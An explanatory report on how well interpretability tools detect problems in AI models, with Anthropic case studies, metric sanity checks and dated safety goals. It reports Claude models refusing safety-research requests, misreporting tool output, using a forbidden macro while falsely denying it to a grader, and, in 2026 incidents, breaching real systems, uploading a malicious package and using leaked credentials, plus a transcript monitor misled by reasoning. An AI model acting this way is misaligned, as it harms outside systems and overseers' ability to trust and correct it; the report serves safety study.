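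The 8 per cent is close to the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce large effects without making the output incoherent, so it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. With only 100 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 per cent. The effect also varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose to only a few per cent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains part, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors on some tests.

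In this case, researchers used a simple white-box method to measure the effect of a problem people already suspected. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case as an example of simple steering working better than more complex techniques.

### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. To look for this in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but one of the descriptions contained the phrase "a constructed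 scenario designed to manipulate me".

Of 16 tests, 10 had more than 5 per cent of their transcripts flagged in this way, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The researchers also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. They needed this comparison because a single flagged description out of 50 was enough to flag a transcript, so small errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be wrongly flagged as test-aware.

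Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that belief and checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. The rate was higher on tests than in ordinary use. On all six tests where they tried steering, it rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone with a sample in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

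These checks support using the measurement to compare tests, but they do not show that a rate of 20 per cent means the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time. On the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a grader who read what the model wrote, partly because the 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might work too, although it could answer dishonestly or infer something it had not noticed at the time. Unspoken awareness is the clearest case in which researchers found something from a model's internals first, but a fair measure of what interpretability added would compare it with asking the model.

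Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. In automated audits, steering against one of the test-awareness directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. On blackmail and two similar tests, misbehaviour stayed near zero. That result is only partly reassuring, because on the blackmail test steering removed nearly all the voiced awareness but left much of the unspoken awareness.

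### Problems that behaviour exposed first

In several other cases, white-box work began with behaviour people had already noticed. An automated behavioural audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one example, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active in the transcript, which raised the possibility that the model was lying.

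An attribution graph suggested that the model had not planned to give a wrong report. It had already computed 491 while processing the question, and this earlier answer influenced its report more than the tool's output did. Features for deception became active only after it had given the wrong report, as if it had detected the discrepancy only then.

White-box work also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages. For one such message, descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and then found such examples. These examples are much stronger evidence for the explanation than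 the descriptions alone.

The UK AI Security Institute had reported that earlier Claude models refused some requests to help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and suspected that the models refused because the requests resembled attempts at misuse. One such request to Opus 4.6 supported this explanation, as features for harmful content were active before the model began its answer. Anthropic had also worried that the model's stated reasons were a cover story, but found no new features for concealment or false excuses active where the model gave those reasons.

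A case from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its most capable frontier model in April 2026, is harder to classify. The instructions for a programming task ruled out macros (shortcuts that run a stored series of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it had not. Both the macro and the false statement were visible in the code. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the activations suggested that the model meant to mislead whatever program would grade the task, a motive it never wrote down. The model's internals therefore provided the first evidence of the motive, but not of the broken rule.

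### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In an assessment from September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

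In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first assumed the model believed this, then investigated whether it did.

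Much of the evidence against that belief came from black-box experiments. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as likely to go ahead. It gave up its original route for uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

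Two white-box tools gave weak evidence that the model had doubts when it called its environment simulated. It did so in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19 per cent) the natural language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own, partly because the autoencoder can invent details. Measuring the same rate in an exercise that really was simulated would make the 19 per cent easier to interpret.

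A second incident involved an unreleased research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model often said no but carried on with the task. The autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such responses, and in none of the responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The strength of this contrast depends on the size of the second group. If the rate were the same 10 in 210, a group of 15 responses would show no such signs about half the time.

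In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real website, so Anthropic did not need the model's internals to establish what it believed. The model wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. Throughout the investigation, Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

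Reading the reasoning can also make detection worse. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because mentions of a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify them as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. A white-box method could therefore appear to add much more when compared with a monitor that reads the reasoning than with one that reads only the actions, so measurements of added value should include both comparisons.

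### Counting what each method found

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | First evidence | What white-box work added |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: test awareness | Behaviour and internals | Measured its effect |
| Opus 4.6: unspoken test awareness | Internals | Found it |
| Opus 4.6: misreported tool output | Behaviour | Explained it |
| Opus 4.6: replies in the wrong language | Behaviour | Explained it and led to the faulty data |
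| Opus 4.6: refusals of safety research | Behaviour | Confirmed the suspected cause |
| Mythos Preview: false statement about a macro | Behaviour for the act, internals for the motive | Suggested the motive |
| Mythos 5: doubts about the simulation | Behaviour | Weakly confirmed them |

Nobody can calculate a success rate from this table, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and outsiders do not know how many other investigations produced nothing. Developers have a reason to describe the cases in which their tools helped. Anthropic does publish some negative results, such as a comparison of Opus 4.6's features at different stages of training that revealed nothing especially worrying, but outsiders can do little to check the selection. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, objects that most of the report consists of Claude evaluating Claude and that outside testers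 get only days to test.

A developer could get a usable count of the findings interpretability adds by setting up two teams before an audit begins. Both would have the same time and the same transcripts, but only one could examine activations, and neither would see the other's findings until both had submitted their lists. Withholding the findings matters because an interpretability team that starts from known behavioural problems will mostly explain them instead of finding new ones. Such explanations are useful, but the developer should count them separately from discoveries.

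A third group would then merge duplicates and confirm each finding. It would need a rule for what counts as one problem, since unspoken awareness on seven tests could count as one or seven. Findings that appear only in activations are the hardest to confirm. The group could require each such finding to predict something that others can check, as the language-switching hypothesis predicted a particular fault in the training data.

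As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the white-box team finds 12 confirmed problems and the black-box team finds 20, with 8 on both lists:

| | Black-box team found | Black-box team missed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box team found | 8 | 4 |
| White-box team missed | 12 | unknown |

The teams found 24 different problems between them, including 4 that only the white-box team found. Those 4 are the white-box team's added value, and they are the kind of signal beyond behavioural methods that Anthropic calls for in its roadmap.

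### Estimating what both methods missed

Ecologists face a similar unknown when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries a mark. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on the two teams' lists. The white-box team found 8 of the black-box team's 20 problems, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all problems, its 12 findings are 40 per cent of the total:

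estimated total = 12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30

missed by both teams = 30 − 24 = 6

By the same reasoning, the black-box team found 67 per cent of the problems, and the two teams together found 80 per cent. These estimates are rough because the lists are short. A standard 95 per cent interval for the total runs from the 24 already found to about 37, so the teams could have missed anywhere from none to about 13.

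The calculation assumes that the problems one team finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other team. Suppose the model has another 20 problems that neither team could have found. The teams' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50. The teams would have missed 26 problems, and the white-box team would have found only 24 per cent of the total. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever problems that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other.

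Shared blind spots are likely in real audits, because a team cannot find a fault in activations that no test causes the model to produce. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Examining activations from its existing tests could easily have missed what happened under those conditions.

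The estimate can also be too high. If developers choose white-box tools to find problems that don't show in behaviour, the two lists may overlap less than they would by chance. An overlap of 4 instead of 8 would raise the estimated total from 30 to 60. Thirty is therefore a minimum only if shared blind spots outweigh this effect.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows that a reassuring estimate can mean little. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million found all four and no others as severe. For these two searches, the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which implies that the two searches together missed none. But that estimate rests on only four cases, and both searches relied on AI to review transcripts. If a model's reasoning made an attack look harmless,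 as it did to Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 case, both searches could have overlooked it.

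## Checking whether a score tracks understanding

A score can rise for years while researchers learn little about how models work. Evaluators can test a metric for this problem before relying on it. Most of these tests compute the score in a case where the right answer is already known, such as a network that has learned nothing.

### Randomising the model

This check became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) recall a 2018 finding that a popular class of saliency methods was insensitive to whether the classifier had been trained. Maps from such methods cannot be evidence of what a classifier has learned.

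In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. They replaced each set of trained weights in Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and random versions, had a language model describe 100 features from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The random versions of the smallest models scored fairly low, but in the larger models the two versions scored similarly. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too.

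The fuzzing score was still measuring something, because it fell to near chance in a control that kept the trained model but gave each token a new random starting list of numbers every time it appeared. In the randomised models, a given token always started from the same list, so a dictionary could find features for single tokens, which are easy to describe. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models stayed tied to one token or a few. The descriptions fitted the features in both cases, so a good fit was not evidence of anything the model had learned.

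Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores cannot show that dictionaries capture learned features, not that dictionaries fail to capture them. A team that promises a fuzzing score of 90 per cent should therefore also publish the score for a randomised copy of the same model and set its target for the difference between the two. This comparison doesn't work for loss recovered, because a random model predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover.

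### Random features in a real model

A second control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds. One has random feature directions and learns only when each feature should be active. Another has random rules for when features respond and learns only their thresholds and directions. The third can adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These are the results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

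| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classifying text with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random response rules | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 in the classification test, so the dictionary with random directions kept 87 per cent of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Explanation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start.

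The paper concludes that the restricted dictionaries match trained ones, but some of these results don't fully support that. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The "near-random" dictionary may therefore have learned real features in diluted form. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the highest possible cosine with such a feature to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68, which partly answers this objection.

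Completely random directions avoid the problem and did much worse at editing. The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and 0.55 is close to failure. Across two designs and three layers, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper recommends considering the gap for each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

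Comparison with random components can also be too weak a test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it choose the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference did not change. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. A judge should require this kind of swap whenever a team claims that components represent specific content.

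### Recovering a known answer

Researchers choose the true features in artificial data, so they can count how many a dictionary finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the simplest version, where every direction was equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9 per cent.

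In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43 per cent, and the dictionaries found almost only the most common features. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its restricted versions remained competitive with the trained version.

This test may be harder in one respect than real dictionary training, because it had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the Gemma dictionaries had one for every 14. The low recovery rates are therefore not estimates of how much dictionaries miss in language models.

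Results from a second artificial benchmark, with correlated features, are more encouraging for reconstruction error. At 20 active features, ranking the four designs by variance explained gave the same order as ranking them by how closely their directions matched the true ones. TopK came first, with 90 per cent of the variance explained and an average best match of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last, with 77 per cent and 0.31. However, variance explained greatly overstated how well the designs had recovered the features. The results therefore support using it to compare designs under fixed conditions, but not to set a level at which a team may say it has found the model's features.

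### Looking for a rival explanation

If two incompatible explanations get the same perfect score, a judge cannot tell from the score which is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

In one study, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for simple logical steps, such as AND and OR, that matched what each neuron in a circuit did. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 altogether. When they started instead from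 two candidate algorithms, they found perfect matches for both, in 159 arrangements.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. But some of the incompatible explanations did involve different algorithms. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations.

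Researchers cannot list every explanation of a language model, but they can exhaustively test a small part of the model. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. In 28 of 32 combinations of question and model, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

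Separate subsets of neurons that can each change a model's answer may still belong to the same mechanism. Suppose a model prefers "Paris" by 1.5 points and changing any one of four neurons lowers that preference by 1. Changing any two is then enough to change the answer, although all four do the same job. The neurons' effects did roughly add up in this way, and separate subsets were more common when the model's initial preference was weak. A team should therefore not present the particular neurons it found as the only ones that matter. If it finds a truly different explanation with the same score, it should look for an intervention that would have different results under the two explanations, and report what happens.

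### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Interventions are usually the strongest evidence for an explanation, but they can succeed without using the model's normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers copy only one direction of an activation from one prompt to another.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later parts of the model use only the second. The activation is (4, 0) on the source prompt and (0, 0) on the target prompt. If a researcher copies only the source activation's component along the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally, the target's activation becomes (2, 2). The second number is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, so the model's answer may change. The researcher could then conclude that the diagonal direction stores the relevant fact, even though copying the whole activation would give (4, 0)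 and leave the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP of GPT-2 small. It seemed to store the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best at locating intermediate quantities on the MIB benchmark. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported, so the method can work. Makelov and colleagues accept that the model might really contain two opposing pathways that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely as a general explanation because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

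Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation gives a simple numerical check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of copying the whole activation ≈ effect of copying the chosen part + effect of copying the rest

If the chosen part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. The part's larger effect does not mean it isolates the concept better. In one published study, a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where copying the whole activation scored 100.

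Much of this excess arises because the usual training for DAS keeps favouring larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect the model itself produces, changing nothing else, most of the excess disappeared. A target based on such interventions should therefore require the direction's effect to match that of the whole activation, rather than to be as large as possible.

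Written descriptions of activations have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that a model trained to describe activations may reconstruct the original text and infer a plausible explanation from that text, and they cite recent studies that found this problem to be common and severe. A fair comparison would give only the text to an equally capable model and check whether it writes the same explanation.

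### What counts as understanding

Researchers who had worked on DAS replied to Makelov and colleagues, partly by arguing that people can still use the directions DAS finds to predict and control the model. Whether this is an adequate reply depends on what counts as understanding.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict a model's behaviour or achieve some other practical end, and many researchers would agree. The argument for this definition is that understanding would be impossible to test if it had no effect on what anyone could predict or do. Méloux and colleagues note that, on this view, it may not matter whether an explanation is unique. They compare this to two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but predict the same motions.

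One objection is that anyone can predict a model's behaviour perfectly by running it, without understanding anything. Defenders can reply that the predictions that count are about situations nobody can stage in a test, such as a model having a real opportunity to take control of its own servers. The illusory direction is a harder case because it does give control. But it also supports the false prediction that copying the whole activation will change the answer, so a sufficiently varied set of predictions would expose it. The weakness of this view is that nobody can check the predictions in advance for the situations that matter most.

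Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *Evaluating Explanations* for judging explanations by a wider set of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, including simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings. Their premise is that several explanations always fit the evidence. Scientists choose among them on other grounds, and in their view interpretability researchers should do so openly.

The experiments by Méloux and colleagues support the premise, but simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks. The researchers ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different account because it has one more component. A defender could answer that simplicity still helps rule out bad explanations, such as a table listing the model's answer to every input tested so far, which fits the data perfectly but predicts nothing about new inputs. But simplicity is valuable there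 because it helps with prediction, so both views lead to the same test. A judge can measure unity separately by counting the different behaviours in which a component plays the role the explanation gives it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that large models have the kind of explanation researchers want. A person can only grasp a short explanation, but a large model's behaviour depends on an enormous number of interacting details. If those details cannot be compressed, any explanation short enough to understand will leave out some that matter. They favour studying higher-level patterns across many components.

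The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is an empirical claim. Some of a model's detail is stored facts, and people can understand how a telephone directory works without memorising the numbers. OpenAI's nine-connection circuit for closing strings shows that some behaviours have short explanations, though the model was trained to make them short. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, however, shortening the proof sharply lowered the accuracy it could guarantee, even for one-layer models.

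The doubt therefore applies more strongly to targets for explaining whole models than to targets for explaining single behaviours. Researchers could test it by measuring how large an explanation must be to reach a fixed level of faithfulness in models of increasing size. If explanations of the same behaviours grow nearly as fast as the models, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right.

### Standards proposed in 2026

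*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* applies its three standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability to a hypothetical translation model. One neuron appears to control the model's choice of a masculine Spanish word for "the doctor". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so "the neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, and both findings are reproducible. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. To tell which is correct, researchers have to predict what the neuron will do for a female doctor, then check.

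The paper rates four families of methods against the three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built around concepts that experts name | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Five of the twelve ratings are "maybe", and the paper sets no threshold for changing a "maybe" to a "yes". The ratings show where evidence is missing, but two judges could easily fill in the table differently.

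The framework from Barez and colleagues is more exact, because it gives formulas for each of its five categories. To test whether an effect is specific to one behaviour, for example, they use:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ sum of effects on the target and all control behaviours

An ablation with an effect of 8 on the target and 1 on each of two controls has a specificity of 0.8. With ten such controls instead of two, the same ablation scores 0.44. A specificity target therefore needs a list of controls fixed in advance.

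Their most direct measure of understanding is how much an explanation helps people predict what a model will do on new inputs:

explanation utility = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share of correct predictions without it

If people correctly predict 70 per cent of a model's answers with an explanation and 60 per cent without it, the explanation's utility is 10 percentage points. This test identifies explanations that are persuasive but do not help. It is expensive, and the result depends on who takes part, because an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be useless to a doctor.

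Barez and colleagues ask teams to define the model and behaviour, choose baselines, repeat the method with different settings, measure all five categories and publish failures as well as successes. Their suggested baselines include random directions and single neurons but not a randomised model, so teams following the protocol should add one.

### Results for each kind of metric

The table combines the results of these checks with those of earlier studies. A dash means there is no clear result. A pass means only that the metric did well in the cases tested.

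| Metric | Randomised model | Random or simpler rival | Known answer | Single explanation, right mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Failed in many settings | Passed, sometimes narrowly | Level misleading, ranking of designs better | Failed: repeated runs can find different features |
| Explanation scores | Failed in larger models | Near tie with near-random features | – | Doubtful where the describer can guess from the text |
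| Circuit faithfulness | – | Passed for the indirect-object circuit | Passed on a tiny model when search and scoring used the same ablation | Failed in tiny networks |
| Effects of learned directions | – | – | – | Failed when the part outdid the whole |
| Attribution-graph scores | – | Mixed against single neurons | Doubtful: perfect reconstruction hid a missing step in a hand-wired network | Failed in the same network |
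| Prompt coverage | – | – | – | No agreed criterion yet |
| Practical tasks | – | Mixed | Failed for at least one benchmark measure | Not needed for a claim of usefulness |
| Planted problems found | – | Mixed against black-box tools | Built into the test, but natural faults may differ | Doubtful where a tool may only search training documents |
| Findings in audits | – | No controlled comparison | No answer key | Interventions support some findings |

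## Writing a dated public goal and judging whether it was met

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the field's best-known public goal, and it uses none of the metrics above.

In the same essay, Amodei also says he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, "a true 'MRI for AI'". That range runs from April 2030 to April 2035. If the 2027 goal described the same achievement, Anthropic would be aiming to finish more than two years before its chief executive expected anyone to. So either the 2027 goal is more modest or Amodei did not expect to meet it.

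The date may reflect when the tools would be needed more than how long the research would take. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how they work. But he advised governments not to require such checks yet, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do. It is similarly unclear what Anthropic would have to do to meet its goal.

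### What the words leave open

The word "problems" could cover almost anything. Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's interpretability team states a narrower aim on its page, to identify problems that are hard to see from the outside. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a mild problem, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. If problems like this count as much as sabotage, a team could find most problems while finding only trivial ones.

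It is also unclear how to count the incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in misconfigured exercises built by one outside partner. One reader might count four problems, while another might count one faulty set-up, which is arguably not a model problem.

"Detect" could mean that white-box work reveals a problem first, or only that it confirms what people had already seen. "Most" presumably means more than half, but nobody knows how many problems a real model has. "Reliably" might mean that a second team would get the same result, that the method works on new models, or that it rarely raises false alarms. The deadline, "by 2027", could mean 1 January, about 20 months after the essay, or 31 December, about 32 months after it.

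Suppose that during 2027 a developer confirms 20 problems in its models, 5 of them serious. By the end of the year, its interpretability tools have flagged 14 of the 20, but only 5 of those before any sign appeared in the model's behaviour. When the team repeats each analysis ten times, 9 of the 20 problems show up at least nine times. The tools flag 2 of the 5 serious problems. When the team runs the tools it had on 1 January on the same 20 problems, they flag 8.

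| What counts as success | Problems | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tools of 31 December | 14 of 20 | 70% | Yes |
| Flagged before behaviour gave a sign | 5 of 20 | 25% | No |
| Flagged in at least nine of ten repeats | 9 of 20 | 45% | No |
| Serious problems flagged | 2 of 5 | 40% | No |
| Flagged by the tools of 1 January | 8 of 20 | 40% | No |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had detected 70 per cent of problems, while a critic could point out that interpretability had discovered a quarter of them. If the models had another 10 problems that nobody found, the detection rate would drop to 14 of 30, or 47 per cent. Amodei's wording also sets no limit on false alarms, so it would allow the tools to raise 35 alarms to find those 14 problems, even though three in five alarms would be false.

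### The criterion in Anthropic's 2026 roadmap

Anthropic set a narrower goal on 19 February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. The goal was to use interpretability in alignment assessments, which examine a model's behaviour and tendencies, in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The target date was 1 October 2026. The original text is in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed or changed goals.

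This goal is easier to judge than the 2027 goal because it has an exact date and a stated baseline of behavioural methods. But Anthropic did not say how much signal would be meaningful or how it would make the comparison. It had high confidence in the other parts of the goal and moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. It did not give a probability for either level of confidence.

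On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. In its update, it called interpretability an important part of its assessments and said that all recent system cards (the reports published with new models) featured evidence from it. This standard is weaker than the original, because a system card could feature white-box evidence that only confirms what behaviour had already shown. Anthropic gave no figures, named no outside judge and did not state whether it had met the interpretability criterion. It did admit that, for another part of the goal, it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

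If one example is enough, Anthropic met the criterion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, a signal that the model's behaviour had not provided. But Anthropic released that model earlier in February, so on this reading it had met the criterion before setting it. If the criterion requires a controlled comparison with behavioural methods, the update contains no evidence either way.

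Another goal set on the same day, also with moderate confidence, was much easier to judge. Anthropic promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the collective results of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It then tested an automated system on 8 questions from the bounty, against 3 generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, compared with weeks to months for the bounty.

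Anthropic also judged this result itself, but it published enough for outsiders to debate, for example, whether eight questions are sufficient. The task was also easier to score than a claim about a model's hidden motives, because testers can directly see whether a jailbreak gets past a classifier.

In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. It said it retired the alignment goal to reflect on which goals are most effective, and it had no replacement ready. The October version no longer has a dated goal for systematic alignment audits, but Anthropic still expects to be carrying them out consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

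In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi had already objected that the roadmap's goals were plans rather than commitments, and that Anthropic would presumably judge whether its own safety arguments were strong. thezvi also accepted that letting a government decide has dangers, because the government could use a veto over model releases as leverage.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

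OpenAI had set an even more ambitious deadline in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. To check that system, it would automate the search for problematic behaviour and internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

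The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. It also said that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. This gave outsiders a role in judging the result, but there was no agreed test and no measure of what the interpretability work had to achieve.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team more than three years before its deadline, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI still published some of the team's interpretability research, including a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 the following month. No outside body had the job of reporting how far the team had got toward its goal.

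### Whether interpretability can be reliable enough

Shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) challenged the hope behind such goals, which is that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda argued that interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and that a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools give misleading results. Many people hold this hope because it seems much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal computation than to tell its overseers what they want to hear. Nanda, who once shared the hope, argued that they were scrutinising black-box methods much more strictly than white-box ones.

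The hardest part is proving that a model is not deceptive, because investigators who find no evidence of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model to rule deception out.

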